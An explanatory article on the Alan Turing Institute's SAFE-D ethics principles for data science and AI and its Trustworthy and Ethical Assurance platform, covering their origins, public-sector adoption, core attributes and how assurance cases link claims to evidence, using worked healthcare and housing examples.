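# The SAFE-D principles and their role in the Turing's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform

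## Where the SAFE-D principles came from and what the TEA platform does

The SAFE-D principles are five ethical principles for data science and artificial intelligence (AI) projects: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. They come from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which teaches them in its courses and has written them into ethics guidance for government. The Institute also runs the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, open-source software that helps a project team use evidence to argue that its system meets an ethical goal.

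In the Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the platform's developers start from the question of how a team should assure its stakeholders or users that it has upheld an ethical principle, such as explainability, from the first design of a technology through to its use. Suppose a council buys a program that ranks applications for housing, and the supplier calls the program fair. An applicant or a regulator may want to know what the supplier means by fairness and what it did to achieve it. A published list of principles is not enough to show this, and neither are test results alone, since someone still has to explain why those tests bear on fairness.

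TEA uses the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or project has a stated quality. A goal claim sits at the top, for example that the ranking program is fair when housing officers use it in this council. The property claims beneath it make the goal more precise and support it. These are narrower statements about the system or about how the team ran the project, such as that the training data cover every group that applies. Evidence, such as test reports and impact assessments, sits at the bottom. The form comes from safety engineering, where manufacturers in fields such as aviation and energy have long written "safety cases" to show regulators that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a defined setting. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) traces one influential version, Goal Structuring Notation, to the University of York in the 1990s. This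 notation lays out the argument as a diagram and was first used in industries such as traffic management and nuclear power.

The top-level goal in a TEA argument does not have to be a SAFE-D principle. The UK Government's case study *Alan Turing Institute and University of York* links TEA to the five principles in the UK's approach to regulating AI, which include contestability and redress. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* describes a later project that applied TEA to the Gemini Principles, which are for digital twins (computer models that are updated to match a physical object or system). SAFE-D gives teams a shared set of goals, while TEA is a method of arguing for whichever goal a team has chosen, so a fault in one is not necessarily a fault in the other.

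### The platform, its makers and its funding

The platform has three parts. The Case Builder is a graphical tool in which a team draws its assurance case and colleagues comment on particular elements. A curriculum teaches the method. The community section holds assurance cases that users have made public, along with argument patterns, which are reusable templates for common kinds of case.

Researchers at the Turing built all this with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, whose background is in the safety of autonomous systems. For work on digital healthcare, they also partnered with the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes workshops the team held over several months with regulators and policymakers, including the Care Quality Commission,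 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and NHS England. These bodies might one day have to read assurance cases, so their involvement has some value, but taking part in a workshop does not commit a regulator to accepting an assurance case as proof.

The Turing pays for the platform's upkeep, and outside grants have paid for much of its development. The institute says the project received support from July 2021 to June 2022 from a hub for trustworthy autonomous systems under UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. From April to December 2023 the project had support from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, in which the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation were partners, and UKRI's BRAID programme supported the work on digital twins from March to September 2024. All three awards went to Christopher Burr,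 a researcher at the Turing. CVD-Net, a research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation, has supported the project since October 2024.

That may be partly because the software is still unfinished. The Alan Turing Institute's changelog records that it was originally called the Ethical Assurance Platform. The Institute's *Versioning Strategy* places it before version 1.0, suitable for "research, testing, and evaluation", and reserves 1.0 for a release that is stable, fully documented and thoroughly reviewed for security. (A citation file in the code repository gives the version as 1.0.0, dated September 2022, but the later numbering overrides it.) Support for plugins is still to come. The Institute's *TEA Skills and Capabilities Resources* includes a warning that some of the training modules it refers to do not yet exist. TEA Techniques, a companion catalogue of methods for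 producing evidence, is available, but the Institute's *Project Information* still lists its integration into the platform as "coming soon".

There is little evidence of the platform's use. Ecosyste.ms' *assuranceplatform*, a snapshot of the code repository, shows 29 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) and eight forks (copies made to work on). These figures suggest that few people outside the project are building on the code, but they don't count people who only use the hosted version. One obstacle to use, according to the government case study, is that a good assurance case needs wide involvement of stakeholders and repeated deliberation, which can take more time and staff than an organisation can spare.

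Times Higher Education reported at the end of November 2026, in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), that an academic review had found the Institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period.

### From FAST to SAFE-D

The principles predate the SAFE-D acronym. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Turing, wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) as a guide for the UK public sector. The guide arranges the ethics of an AI project in three layers, from the most general to the most concrete.

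The most general layer consists of the SUM Values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work with data. The four values are respect, connect, care and protect. Leslie drew them from bioethics and human rights, and they help a team consider whom a project may affect and judge whether it is ethically permissible at all. The second layer consists of the FAST Track Principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, which concern how a team carries out its project, so that the result is free of discrimination, safe and worthy of public trust. The most concrete layer is a process-based governance framework, a set of procedures for applying the values and principles at each step of the work and documenting how this was done.

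SAFE-D descends from the FAST Track Principles, so their scope affects what one can expect of it. In Leslie's scheme, the question of whether to build a system at all fell mainly under the SUM Values. A team that used only the FAST principles would have had good guidance on running a project responsibly but less on whether to drop it.

The guide did not use assurance cases. The link between the two appears in guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, which the Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published together in 2020. Its *Annexe 5* introduces "argument-based assurance cases" and contrasts them with an older style of regulation, in which general standards prescribed how to build every system and governance often meant ticking boxes afterwards. An assurance case starts at the beginning of a project with what the annexe calls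 "top-level normative goals", the high-level aims that a system has to meet, given the harm it could do where people will use it.

The annexe names four such goals: a system should be fair, with its biases mitigated; someone should be responsible for it; it should be safe and perform well; and it should do good and avoid harm. These goals overlap with both the FAST and SAFE-D lists but match neither. More importantly, the annexe treated fairness as safety had traditionally been treated, as something a developer could argue for claim by claim. The annexe lists Leslie's guide as further reading, and the phrase "top-level normative goals" appears again in the Turing's later work.

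Burr and Leslie made the idea into a general method in *Ethical Assurance*, dated 12 October 2021. They complained that existing research on assuring machine learning was too narrow. It tended to overlook what happens before data collection, such as past discrimination that the data will reflect. It also looked for technical fixes to social problems and argued for a small set of goals, chiefly safety and security. For example, Ward and Habli had published a template in 2020 for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its context. Burr and Leslie thought the template valuable, but it justified interpretability by the need to show that a system is safe to operate. A patient might instead want to understand a model's output in order to give informed consent to a treatment, and an argument about safety has no obvious place for that reason. They therefore proposed to keep the structure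 of the safety case but allow its top-level goal to be an ethical goal other than safety.

In stating this aim, they named "sustainability, accountability, fairness, or explainability". These are four of the five SAFE-D principles, in the order that spells "SAFE", with explainability replacing transparency from the FAST list. There is no data principle or acronym yet.

The earliest text that can be found using the acronym is a proposal that the Turing wrote for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, whose Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence was then drafting elements of a legal framework for AI. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed a sequence of risk analysis, stakeholder engagement and impact assessment, ending in an assurance case. It included the "SAFE-D goals" as a starting list to help teams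 choose what the case should argue for. The S stood for safety, where later versions mostly have sustainability, and the D covered data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. The proposal also recommended putting all of its procedures on "a single digital platform".

Leslie and colleagues state that they completed the framework and submitted it in September 2021, which would put the acronym a few weeks before *Ethical Assurance*. However, the public version dates from February 2022 and mentions a decision that the Council's committee took in December 2021. Somebody therefore edited the text after submission and could have added the list of goals then.

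Teaching materials from the same months help a little in dating SAFE-D. The Turing Commons, the Institute's collection of open courses, issued a handbook on responsible research and innovation on 1 November 2021. The catalogue entry for the Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Commons* (2021) does not mention SAFE-D, but a companion course on public engagement refers readers to the responsible research course for a fuller treatment of the principles. Burr's slides, *Project Lifecycle*, present all five principles (under the spelling "SAFED") and list "core attributes" for each, the named components that later guidance also uses. The slides are undated but link to the October paper. There is therefore a case for dating SAFE-D to as early as September 2021, though the earliest secure date is February 2022. By May 2022 the acronym had also appeared in a guide for developers, *Data Justice in Practice*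 (2022).

The Open Source Initiative's *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI*, which announces a webinar with Leslie and two Turing colleagues, gives a different origin, crediting the principles to "Leslie, 2019". Taken literally this is wrong, because the principles in the 2019 guide spell FAST, but it is fair to trace the ideas to that guide. Accountability, fairness and sustainability come straight from it. The guide also discussed explaining a system's outcomes, under transparency, and fairness in data, under fairness, which together include much of what the E and D in SAFE-D now cover. The webinar page's descriptions of the five goals, however, follow those in the later Council of Europe proposal almost sentence for sentence. The proposal is therefore the source to cite for the SAFE-D list itself, and the 2019 guide for the ideas behind it.

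### Use by public bodies

The Turing was probably the first institution to use the SAFE-D principles. According to the Open Source Initiative's page, the Institute has built them into TREx, the ethical review process for its own research projects.

The clearest case of SAFE-D's use outside the Institute is at the Ministry of Justice, which runs the courts and prisons of England and Wales. Its *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework*, published on 5 June 2025, puts SAFE-D at the centre of the department's ethics process, with "data responsibility" as the fifth principle. Project teams hold a workshop on the principles in each of three phases. During design they identify which principles matter for the project, during development they reflect on them, and at deployment they turn to assurance. The teams are responsible for completing the process, which runs alongside existing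 legal checks such as data protection impact assessments. A companion booklet, *SAFE-D Principles*, presents the principles to staff as goals for discussion, not rules. The introduction does not mention the TEA platform, so as far as that document shows, the department has adopted the principles without the Turing's software.

This is real adoption, but not independent of the Institute, because Turing staff produced the ministry's materials after a long engagement with people in the department. They had done similar work before. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024), a framework for the Department for Business and Trade, takes up the process-based governance from Leslie's 2019 guide.

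The UK Government's general guidance for the public sector, the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), does not adopt SAFE-D. It was published on 18 December 2025 and succeeds the Data Ethics Framework, which Leslie had written the 2019 guide to complement. Its seven principles are transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Only accountability and fairness have the same names as SAFE-D principles. Explainability is again part of transparency, as it was in 2019.

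The drafters certainly knew the Turing's work. The UK Government's launch announcement, *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), lists the Institute among the outside experts they worked with and includes a warm endorsement from Leslie. The drafters also gathered comments from more than 100 users across government, and they extended the previous edition's three principles (fairness, accountability and transparency) instead of adopting a new set from elsewhere. The framework does not replace departments' own guidance, so a data scientist at the Ministry of Justice has two lists of principles to work from.

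## What the five principles mean

Burr and Leslie wanted assurance cases to argue for more than safety. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, illustrate why with an invented company whose machine learning tool predicts whether a patient has a disease. The tool's average accuracy across internal and external tests is 98%, which the company cites as evidence that it is "safe to deploy in a clinical pathway". But the wrong predictions may all fall on one group of patients. In their diagram of 100 patients, the tool is right about all 98 people in the larger group and wrong about both people in the smaller one.

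The tool's error rate for that group depends on the group's size. With overall accuracy at 98%, the tool is wrong about every member if the group makes up 2% of patients, about one member in five if it makes up 10%, and about one in 25 if it makes up half. Data that could produce such a gap are easy to find. Burr and colleagues cite a systematic review of open collections of skin cancer images, in which Wen and colleagues found "massive under-representation" of people with darker skin.

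Burr and colleagues ask about such a tool, "safe for whom?" A safety engineer could fairly reply that a tool that fails a whole group of patients is not safe, and that a competent safety case would report accuracy for each group. Burr and colleagues more or less accept this, since they call safety and fairness "deeply intertwined". So the example works better as a warning about averages than as proof that safety cannot cover fairness. The case for further principles is stronger where safety has little to contribute, as with the informed consent that Burr and Leslie had in mind. A tool could also be equally accurate for everyone even though its makers had no proper basis for using the medical records they trained it on.

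SAFE-D adds these other goals and keeps safety as a component of sustainability. Each principle has core attributes that narrow it and make it easier to apply. The table shows the attributes listed in Burr's slides, *Project Lifecycle*, beside those in the Ministry of Justice's *SAFE-D principles booklet* of June 2025.

| Principle | Core attributes in the slides | Core attributes in the 2025 booklet |
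|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Safety; security; robustness; reliability; accuracy and performance | The same five |
| Accountability | Traceability; answerability; auditability; clear data provenance and lineage; accessibility; reproducibility | The same, without reproducibility |
| Fairness | Bias mitigation; diversity and inclusiveness; non-discrimination; equality | The same four |
| Explainability | Interpretability; responsible model selection; accessible rationale explanation; implementation and user training | The same, plus reproducibility |
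| Data: quality | Adequacy of quantity and quality; source integrity and measurement accuracy; timeliness and recency; balance and representativeness; relevance, appropriateness and domain knowledge | The first three |
| Data: integrity | Attributable; consistent, legible and accurate; complete; contemporaneous; responsible data management; data traceability and auditability | Responsible data management |
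| Data: protection and privacy | Consent or other legitimate basis; data security; data minimisation; transparency; proportionality; purpose limitation | Legal and organisational compliance |

### Sustainability

A sustainable project, in this sense, has outputs that are safe, secure, robust and reliable. Its team also keeps considering the harm the system could do after deployment, even once the project ends. *Project Lifecycle* calls this "a long-term (or sustainable) form of safety".

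The Alan Turing Institute defined the attributes more fully in its 2023 guide for the Department for Business and Trade. Safety there includes the resources needed to keep a system safe over time. For instance, someone may have to check whether the data and social setting still match the conditions in which the model was trained. Security means that nobody can alter the system without authority and that authorised users can still access it during an attack. A robust system works under harsh conditions, including when the people who install it make mistakes. A reliable system behaves exactly as its designers intended, even if their specification was bad. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct output, though a team may give more weight to the errors with the worst consequences.

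In the earlier example of a program that ranks housing applications for a council, benefit rules or the mix of applicants may change over the next five years, and the rankings may then no longer reflect need. Under sustainability, the program's team might ask who will notice if this happens and who will have the budget to correct the rankings.

Sustainability here mostly excludes environmental harm, though many readers will expect it to be included. None of the five attributes concerns energy, water or emissions. *Data Justice in Practice* comes closest, describing sustainability as a property of safety that "goes beyond environmental sustainability", with the project's ecological footprint as the example. This implies that the footprint counts, but the rest of the definition is about safe operation and the involvement of affected people. By the 2023 guide, the Alan Turing Institute had rewritten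 the sentence so that safety goes beyond "mere operational safety", and had removed the mention of the footprint.

Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) give the environment more attention in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One*, a workbook that teaches civil servants about sustainability through the SUM Values. They include the wellbeing of the biosphere under "care", and under "protect" they ask teams to consider future generations and people elsewhere in the world. However, these are prompts for judging whether a project is permissible, not core attributes. A team that worked only from the core attributes could finish an argument for sustainability without measuring how much electricity its model uses.

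### Accountability

Accountability partly means that people should be able to understand how a team ran its project and why it reached a particular decision. It also means that named people hold clear responsibilities, which matters more when a project is confidential and full transparency would be inappropriate. The Alan Turing Institute's course text *Responsible Public Engagement in Data Science and AI* connects clear responsibility with redress, since people harmed by a system may be unable to pursue a grievance if nobody tracked responsibility from start to finish.

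Traceability requires clear documentation of every stage, from data collection to the system's retirement. Data provenance and lineage are the part of that record covering where the data came from and how the team altered them. Answerability is a chain of human responsibility for outcomes that automation helped to produce. Those people also need evidence to justify what they did, which is called auditability. Accessibility here means that people can find and understand information about the process. If a project is reproducible, others can repeat its steps and get the same result.

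*Data Justice in Practice* has a seventh attribute, responsible governance, which includes appointing a data protection officer and perhaps an independent oversight board. The Ministry of Justice leaves this attribute out but asks for a designated contact and a handover procedure for when responsibilities change, which is sensible in a civil service where staff often move between posts. For the housing program, one might ask which official has to answer an applicant who thinks the program ranked her too low, and whether that official could reconstruct what the program did on the day it ranked her.

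### Fairness

The definition of fairness builds on legal ideas of equality and justice. *Project Lifecycle* includes social justice, diversity and people's socioeconomic capabilities in it, as well as non-discrimination, equitable outcomes and fair procedure. The Alan Turing Institute's 2023 guide adds the view of affected communities, who may regard a technology as disproportionately harmful even if it passes a statistical test.

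Two of the attributes concern how the team works. Bias mitigation means reducing unfair distortions, though nobody can remove bias completely. Diversity and inclusiveness mean involving a representative range of people in the design. The other two concern the system's effects. Non-discrimination rules out treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or disability. Equality requires everyone to end up with equal rights and equal access to what the system provides.

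Bias mitigation gets the most practical detail of the four. The Alan Turing Institute separates social bias (existing patterns of discrimination), statistical bias (systematic deviation from the true result) and cognitive bias (errors of judgement, including the team's own). Better sampling can correct some statistical bias, but even a perfect sample can reflect past injustice. According to the guide, a project team can do little about the social causes, but the project should at least not perpetuate or worsen existing bias, though a public body should go further because of its legal duties on equality.

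Another risk is "label bias", where the quantity a model predicts does not mean the same thing for everyone. The guide's example is a health model that measures wellbeing by disease and hospital stays, when poorer patients may think of wellbeing as secure access to food. The housing team could similarly ask whether its measure of need works for people who stopped applying because the council used to turn them away.

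### Explainability

Explainability matters because people cannot make informed decisions using a system they do not understand. It is broader than interpretability, which is the ability to see how and why a model produced a particular output. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, is easier to interpret than a large neural network. Whether anyone can explain the decision also depends on the wider system and the expertise of the people using it.

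Burr and colleagues raise three questions about explainability in healthcare: how did the developers build and evaluate the tool, how uncertain are its results, and who will use it? A display that reports a "90% chance of a positive result" may look like an explanation while hiding a wide range of possible values and several assumptions in the model.

Responsible model selection means preferring a more interpretable model where an opaque one would put people's rights or wellbeing at risk. A team that still chooses the opaque model needs the resources to explain it in other ways, such as with a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates it. An accessible rationale gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language. User training covers the system's limits and the mistakes of trusting automation too much or too little. In the council's case, a housing officer should be able to tell an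 applicant in a few plain sentences why she is fortieth on the list and how much confidence the ranking deserves.

### Data stewardship

The data principle has three parts. Data quality is whether a dataset is relevant, representative, complete and up to date at a given moment. Data integrity concerns what happens to the dataset during the project. Records should show who observed what and when, and later changes should be traceable. Data protection and privacy follow the law, and their attributes include having a legitimate basis for using personal data, holding no more data than the purpose requires (minimisation) and using it only for the purpose stated at the outset (purpose limitation).

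The Alan Turing Institute's course text says that a lawful use may not be morally acceptable, and recommends public engagement to find out whether it is. For example, can participants who consented to a study withdraw later, and is it easy to do so? Similarly, the council needs to establish whether applicants who disclosed an illness to get medical priority knew that it might use the information to train a ranking program.

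Seventeen of the 36 attributes in the slides belong to the data principle, while fairness has four. The imbalance probably reflects how much law and established practice already existed for handling data, and it does not mean that data matter more than fairness.

### What the Ministry of Justice changed

The Ministry of Justice's booklet has 24 attributes. All the cuts are under the data principle, where five attributes remain. Some of the removed material is still covered in different words. For example, the booklet groups relevance and representativeness under the adequacy of the data. It also replaces the six attributes for protection and privacy with one, legal and organisational compliance, so teams no longer have a separate prompt to ask whether they could manage with less data. The law still requires them to ask, but a data scientist who is not a lawyer may find "compliance" a less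 useful reminder than "minimisation".

The Alan Turing Institute's 2023 guide had already made these cuts before the ministry did. It has the same five data attributes and places reproducibility under explainability. Moving reproducibility there looks careless, because the guide still describes it as dependent on "the above four properties". That wording goes back to *Data Justice in Practice*, where the attributes above it included traceability and auditability. In its new position, reproducibility appears to depend on user training.

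The Ministry of Justice did add wording for criminal justice. Fairness now involves balancing the interests of victims, defendants, prisoners, families and staff while protecting the public. Security includes the danger to vulnerable people if someone gains unauthorised access to information about them. Teams must also work out which of their data count as law-enforcement data, because different legal requirements apply to those data.

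The ministry's version of non-discrimination rules out treating protected groups "unfairly or less favourably", whereas earlier versions had "differently or less favourably". The change may be an improvement because, read literally, the earlier wording would forbid helpful adjustments for disabled people.

### Why the letters keep changing

In *Data Justice in Practice* the S stands for safety, and sustainability is a property beneath it. *Project Lifecycle* makes sustainability the principle and safety the property. Both versions include security, robustness, reliability and accuracy, which limits the difference between them. Turing staff have also named the principle in different ways. Leslie presented it as safety in a webinar on open-source AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary. Whitaker (2023), a Turing colleague on the same panel, lists "Safety and sustainability" as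 a single item in the slides *Open source practices underpinning the SAFE-D principles*.

Some publications use SSAFE-D, with one S for sustainability and one for safety. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the introduction to the Turing's workbooks for the public sector, gives safety its own self-assessment and risk management process. For sustainability, Leslie and colleagues use stakeholder impact assessments, in which a team works through a project's possible harms and benefits, involving the people affected where appropriate. The website of the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme* also lists sustainability and technical safety separately.

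This division is clearer because engineers can test much of a system's technical safety alone but cannot judge its social effects without talking to other people. But the Turing has not applied it fully. Its 2023 guide defines six principles but has only five tables of attributes, and the sustainability table lists the usual five technical attributes. Readers of a claim that a system is "sustainable" therefore need to check which version its makers used.

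The D originally stood for data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. By March 2023 it had become "data stewardship", the term Burr, Fischer and Rincon (2023) used in *Responsible Research and Innovation* for a Turing Commons course. The entry for TEA in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "responsible data stewardship", and the Ministry of Justice uses "data responsibility". The shorter names are easier to remember, but the original was more specific about what a team should check.

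### Overlaps and tensions

The five principles overlap a good deal. Security appears under both sustainability and data, and auditability under both accountability and data. Bias in the training data is a matter of both fairness and data quality. *Data Justice in Practice* lists "accountability" and "lawfulness, fairness, and transparency" as attributes of data protection, which is itself part of the data principle.

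This is partly because the principles serve different purposes. In his 2019 guide, Leslie called accountability and transparency "end-to-end governing principles" and gave fairness and sustainability a more dependent role. SAFE-D puts all five on one level, but the dependence remains, because a team can hardly show that its system is fair without the records that accountability requires. The overlap does little harm in a list meant to help people think of things to check. It would matter if someone scored a project on each principle and added up the results, because the same work would count twice.

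Leslie pointed out that transparency, accountability and fairness are also data protection principles, so a team that processes personal data must comply with them by law. The Ministry of Justice tells its staff that the SAFE-D principles "are not absolute", but this legal duty limits the trade-offs a team can make. A team may decide to put more effort into explainability than into robustness, but it cannot give up a lawful basis for using personal data in return for a more accurate model.

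The principles can also conflict with each other. If the council explained in full why one applicant ranks below another, it could reveal the other person's illness. Under the definition of accountability, clear responsibility can take the place of full transparency where full transparency would be wrong. A similar conflict exists within the data principle. Under data integrity, an audit trail should show that nobody has deleted anything, but under data protection, people may have a right to have inaccurate data about them erased. A team can usually satisfy both by recording the deletion without keeping the deleted data.

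Fairness can conflict with data minimisation. The company with the 98% accurate tool could discover its problem only by knowing which group each patient belonged to, which may mean collecting sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that the diagnosis does not need. Under the attributes, minimisation allows whatever data a stated purpose requires, but the company would have to name testing for bias as a purpose from the beginning.

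Accuracy and interpretability are harder to reconcile. A neural network may predict better than a decision tree but be much harder to understand, so explainability can conflict with accuracy, which is an attribute of sustainability. The Alan Turing Institute's course text suggests asking the public about such trade-offs. The Ministry of Justice tells teams to weigh the principles by "how they align with project goals". Taken literally, this would let a team whose goal is to process cases faster put fairness last. The ministry's booklet also recommends involving stakeholders wherever possible, and some of them, such as defendants and victims, may not share the team's goals.

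## How a principle is turned into claims and evidence

The core attributes help a team think of things to check. To assure anyone that a particular system is fair, the team also has to turn the attributes into statements about that system and show that the statements are true. Burr and Leslie illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital tool that triages incoming patients. Its machine learning model uses a patient's symptoms and physiological measurements to estimate the risk that they will get worse, and the tool then offers guidance to the clinician.

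The team starts work on the argument before it builds the tool. Suppose the hospital serves an area where many people have poor working conditions, and the planned dataset has no information about those conditions. The model may then misjudge the risk to these patients. If the team notices this during planning, it can collect different data rather than risk having to start again after training the model. Early reflection may also convince the team that the risks outweigh the benefits, in which case Burr and Leslie think it should drop the project.

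### Stating the goal

The claim that the tool "is fair" is too vague to argue for because people mean different things by fairness. The team in the example worries that the tool may classify some groups of patients less well than others and may sway clinicians' diagnoses and recommendations. Both problems could make health outcomes more unequal, so the team takes fairness to mean health equity. Burr and colleagues later started from the World Health Organization's definition of health equity, the absence of unfair, avoidable and remediable differences in health between groups.

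Burr and Leslie's first draft of a goal claim is that use of the tool "helps advance health equity". Their improved version also names the people who will use it (healthcare professionals) and the context (a formal healthcare setting). The team can keep the claim short by attaching further details to each part, such as the type of algorithm or a definition of equity. Context can change what a principle requires. For example, an explanation that suits adults deciding whether to consent to cancer treatment may be of little use in a mental health service whose patients cannot make such decisions themselves.

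However, the improved version replaces "helps advance" with the much weaker "can help advance". Nearly any triage tool could advance equity in some circumstances, so a team could establish this claim even about a tool that made outcomes less equal in its own hospital. It would be harder, but more useful, to establish that the tool misses fewer emergencies among poorer patients than the hospital's existing triage does.

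The team is concerned with explainability as well as equity, because clinicians have to be able to explain the tool's assessments for patients to understand and consent to their treatment. Burr and Leslie describe four ways to relate fairness to explainability. Explainability can be a sub-goal that helps to establish fairness, or fairness can be a sub-goal of explainability. The two can also be joint goals supported by some of the same claims, or the team can write a separate assurance case for each.

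Burr and Leslie make explainability a sub-goal of fairness to keep their example simple, and they do not recommend any one arrangement in general. The choice still affects what the team must show. As a sub-goal, explainability matters only as far as it contributes to fairness, so a tool that all patients found equally hard to understand might pass. Burr and Leslie had objected to justifying interpretability by safety for a similar reason. Separate cases for fairness and explainability avoid this problem but could hide a conflict between the two, for example if the model that clinicians find easiest to understand is less accurate for a minority of patients.

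### Finding the property claims

With the goal settled, the team looks for narrower claims that would together support it. One way is to go through the project lifecycle, the Turing's model of a project as design, development and deployment, and ask what each stage needs. Burr and Leslie give three examples:

- When the team analyses its data, it should consider diagnostic access bias, which arises because some people find it harder than others to see a doctor or get tested. Poorer patients may then be missing from the records, or the records may give a false picture of how common a disease is among them.
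- When the team reports on the model, it should document how representative the data are without compromising patients' privacy.
- Once the tool is in use, clinicians should be able to question its assessments, as a safeguard against errors.

The team turns actions into claims once it has completed them. For example, to address diagnostic access bias, it asks clinical experts and social care workers who know the site where the data originated to examine the dataset. It can then claim that it consulted a panel of experts to assess the data and minimise the effect of bias before building the model. This claim may be necessary, but Burr and Leslie point out that it cannot support the goal alone. The assurance case also needs other claims, including subordinate ones about which kinds of bias the experts looked for.

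The other way is to start from a principle's core attributes. A team arguing for fairness, for example, can ask what bias mitigation, non-discrimination and each of the other attributes would mean for its tool. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a reusable template for fairness arguments that researchers developed with stakeholders in 2022. The template is built on bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact.

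The claim about the panel concerns the team's conduct, not the tool. Burr and Leslie want claims about both, because they think an assurance case should also show that a project's governance was legitimate. Claims about conduct are also needed for a practical reason, since testing a tool cannot settle every question about its fairness. A test can measure how often the tool misjudges poorer patients, but it cannot establish whether anyone asked those patients what they would regard as fair, or who will notice if accuracy declines next year. Some SAFE-D principles, such as accountability, are largely about conduct.

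Good conduct is easier to demonstrate than good results, which is a danger when one claim covers both. The claim about the panel combines the statement that the team consulted experts with the statement that the effect of bias is now minimal. Minutes of the meeting could prove that the consultation took place without showing that the effect of bias is minimal. A careful team would make these separate claims and find separate evidence for each.

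### Evidence and warrants

The team next links its claims to documents, each of which may support several claims. For instance, an equality impact assessment from the start of the triage project could support two claims about the project, if the team cites the relevant section for each. Reusing a document saves work, but a fault in it can weaken several parts of the argument. Burr and Leslie suggest that regulators could require activities that produce useful evidence.

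How much evidence a claim needs depends partly on who will read the case. A colleague in an internal review may accept a statement that an external auditor would want documented. Burr and Leslie borrow three tests from the law: evidence should be relevant to the claim, material (able to affect the outcome) and admissible. Courts exclude some relevant evidence, such as hearsay, but Burr and Leslie offer no general rule for what an assurance case should admit. They leave much to the judgement of the people who receive the case.

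Even good evidence may not support a claim without a further reason, called the warrant. Burr and Leslie take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, someone who hears a knock can reasonably conclude that a friend is at the door only if the friend was due to arrive then.

In the triage example, the team claims that the model's outputs are fair because it trained the model with a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition on how the results may differ between groups. Its evidence is the results of that process. The team still needs to show that the constraint was suitable. Burr and colleagues note that there are many statistical measures of fairness and that a model often cannot satisfy them all at once, so the team had to choose. Burr and Leslie suggest the warrant that a representative group of stakeholders and experts deliberated and selected the constraint as the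 most appropriate.

A missing warrant can hide a serious mistake. In the example, the team adjusts the model so that its output is uncorrelated with a protected attribute. Suppose that attribute is age and older patients deteriorate more often. Risk scores uncorrelated with age would then underestimate the danger to many of them. The tool could pass all its tests and still be unsafe and, on most views, unfair. Writing down a warrant gives the team a chance to notice this, but doesn't guarantee a good decision. A representative group can still choose badly, and the suggested wording is better at showing that the choice was legitimate than that it was right. Burr and Leslie also accept that teams may write their warrants last, with the risk that they look for a reason to fit evidence they already have.

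### What the platform allows

Burr and Leslie made their method simpler than Goal Structuring Notation so that more people could take part, and the current software is simpler still. The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* has four core elements, and the software blocks links that the guide does not permit. The table applies the elements to the triage tool.

| Element | Purpose | What can go directly beneath it | Triage example |
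|---|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The statement that the whole case argues for | Strategies; property claims | Clinicians' use of the tool in hospital advances health equity |
| Strategy | An explanation of how the argument divides | Property claims | Argue separately about the data, the model and its use |
| Property claim | A testable statement about the system or project | Property claims; strategies; evidence | Experts checked the dataset for diagnostic access bias |
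| Evidence | Information that supports one or more property claims | Nothing | The experts' report |

Strategies are optional, but a team cannot attach evidence directly to the goal. It has to make at least one property claim in between, and the claim must be one that could conceivably be wrong.

The Alan Turing Institute's earlier introduction, *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, listed context as a fifth element, and the TEA Platform's current training module, *Your First Sip of TEA*, still includes it among the elements. In the guide, context is an attribute, a note that a team attaches to a goal claim, property claim or strategy. The change makes little practical difference, because context limits where a claim holds either way. For example, a claim about trained staff using a system in a hospital does not extend to patients using it at home.

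The rules limit how a team can combine goals. The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024), an early draft, allows only one goal claim per case, so a case cannot have both fairness and explainability as goals. The current guide allows more than one goal claim with a "module extension", but none of its permitted links connects two goals, so a team that wants explainability as a sub-goal of fairness would have to write it as a property claim.

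The warrant is no longer an element. It is not in the guide, and the TEA Platform's current glossary has no entry for it. Besides context, a team can attach justifications and assumptions to its claims, and these can hold some of the warrant's content. One sample justification in the guide is that a team selected its fairness metrics based on workshops with stakeholders, which is nearly the warrant from the triage example. A team could also write the warrant as a property claim, such as that the chosen constraint is suitable for triage. This might be an improvement, since the team could then support it with evidence.

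The platform no longer has a fixed place for the warrant, the reason that connects a piece of evidence to a claim. Teams can attach justifications to claims but not to evidence, so if three documents support one claim, the diagram may not show which of them a justification is about. The guide doesn't require a justification either, so a team can put a test report under a claim without explaining why the test bears on it. Strategies cannot hold the warrant, because under the draft standard they must not contain anything that affects the argument's validity. The glossary's criteria for judging evidence include relevance, reliability and sufficiency. A reviewer who considers relevance will think about the warrant, but may have to guess at reasoning that the team should have supplied.

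### Two case studies in healthcare

Burr and colleagues used real research projects to try both ways of finding property claims. Both systems they studied were still in development, and neither study produced a complete assurance case.

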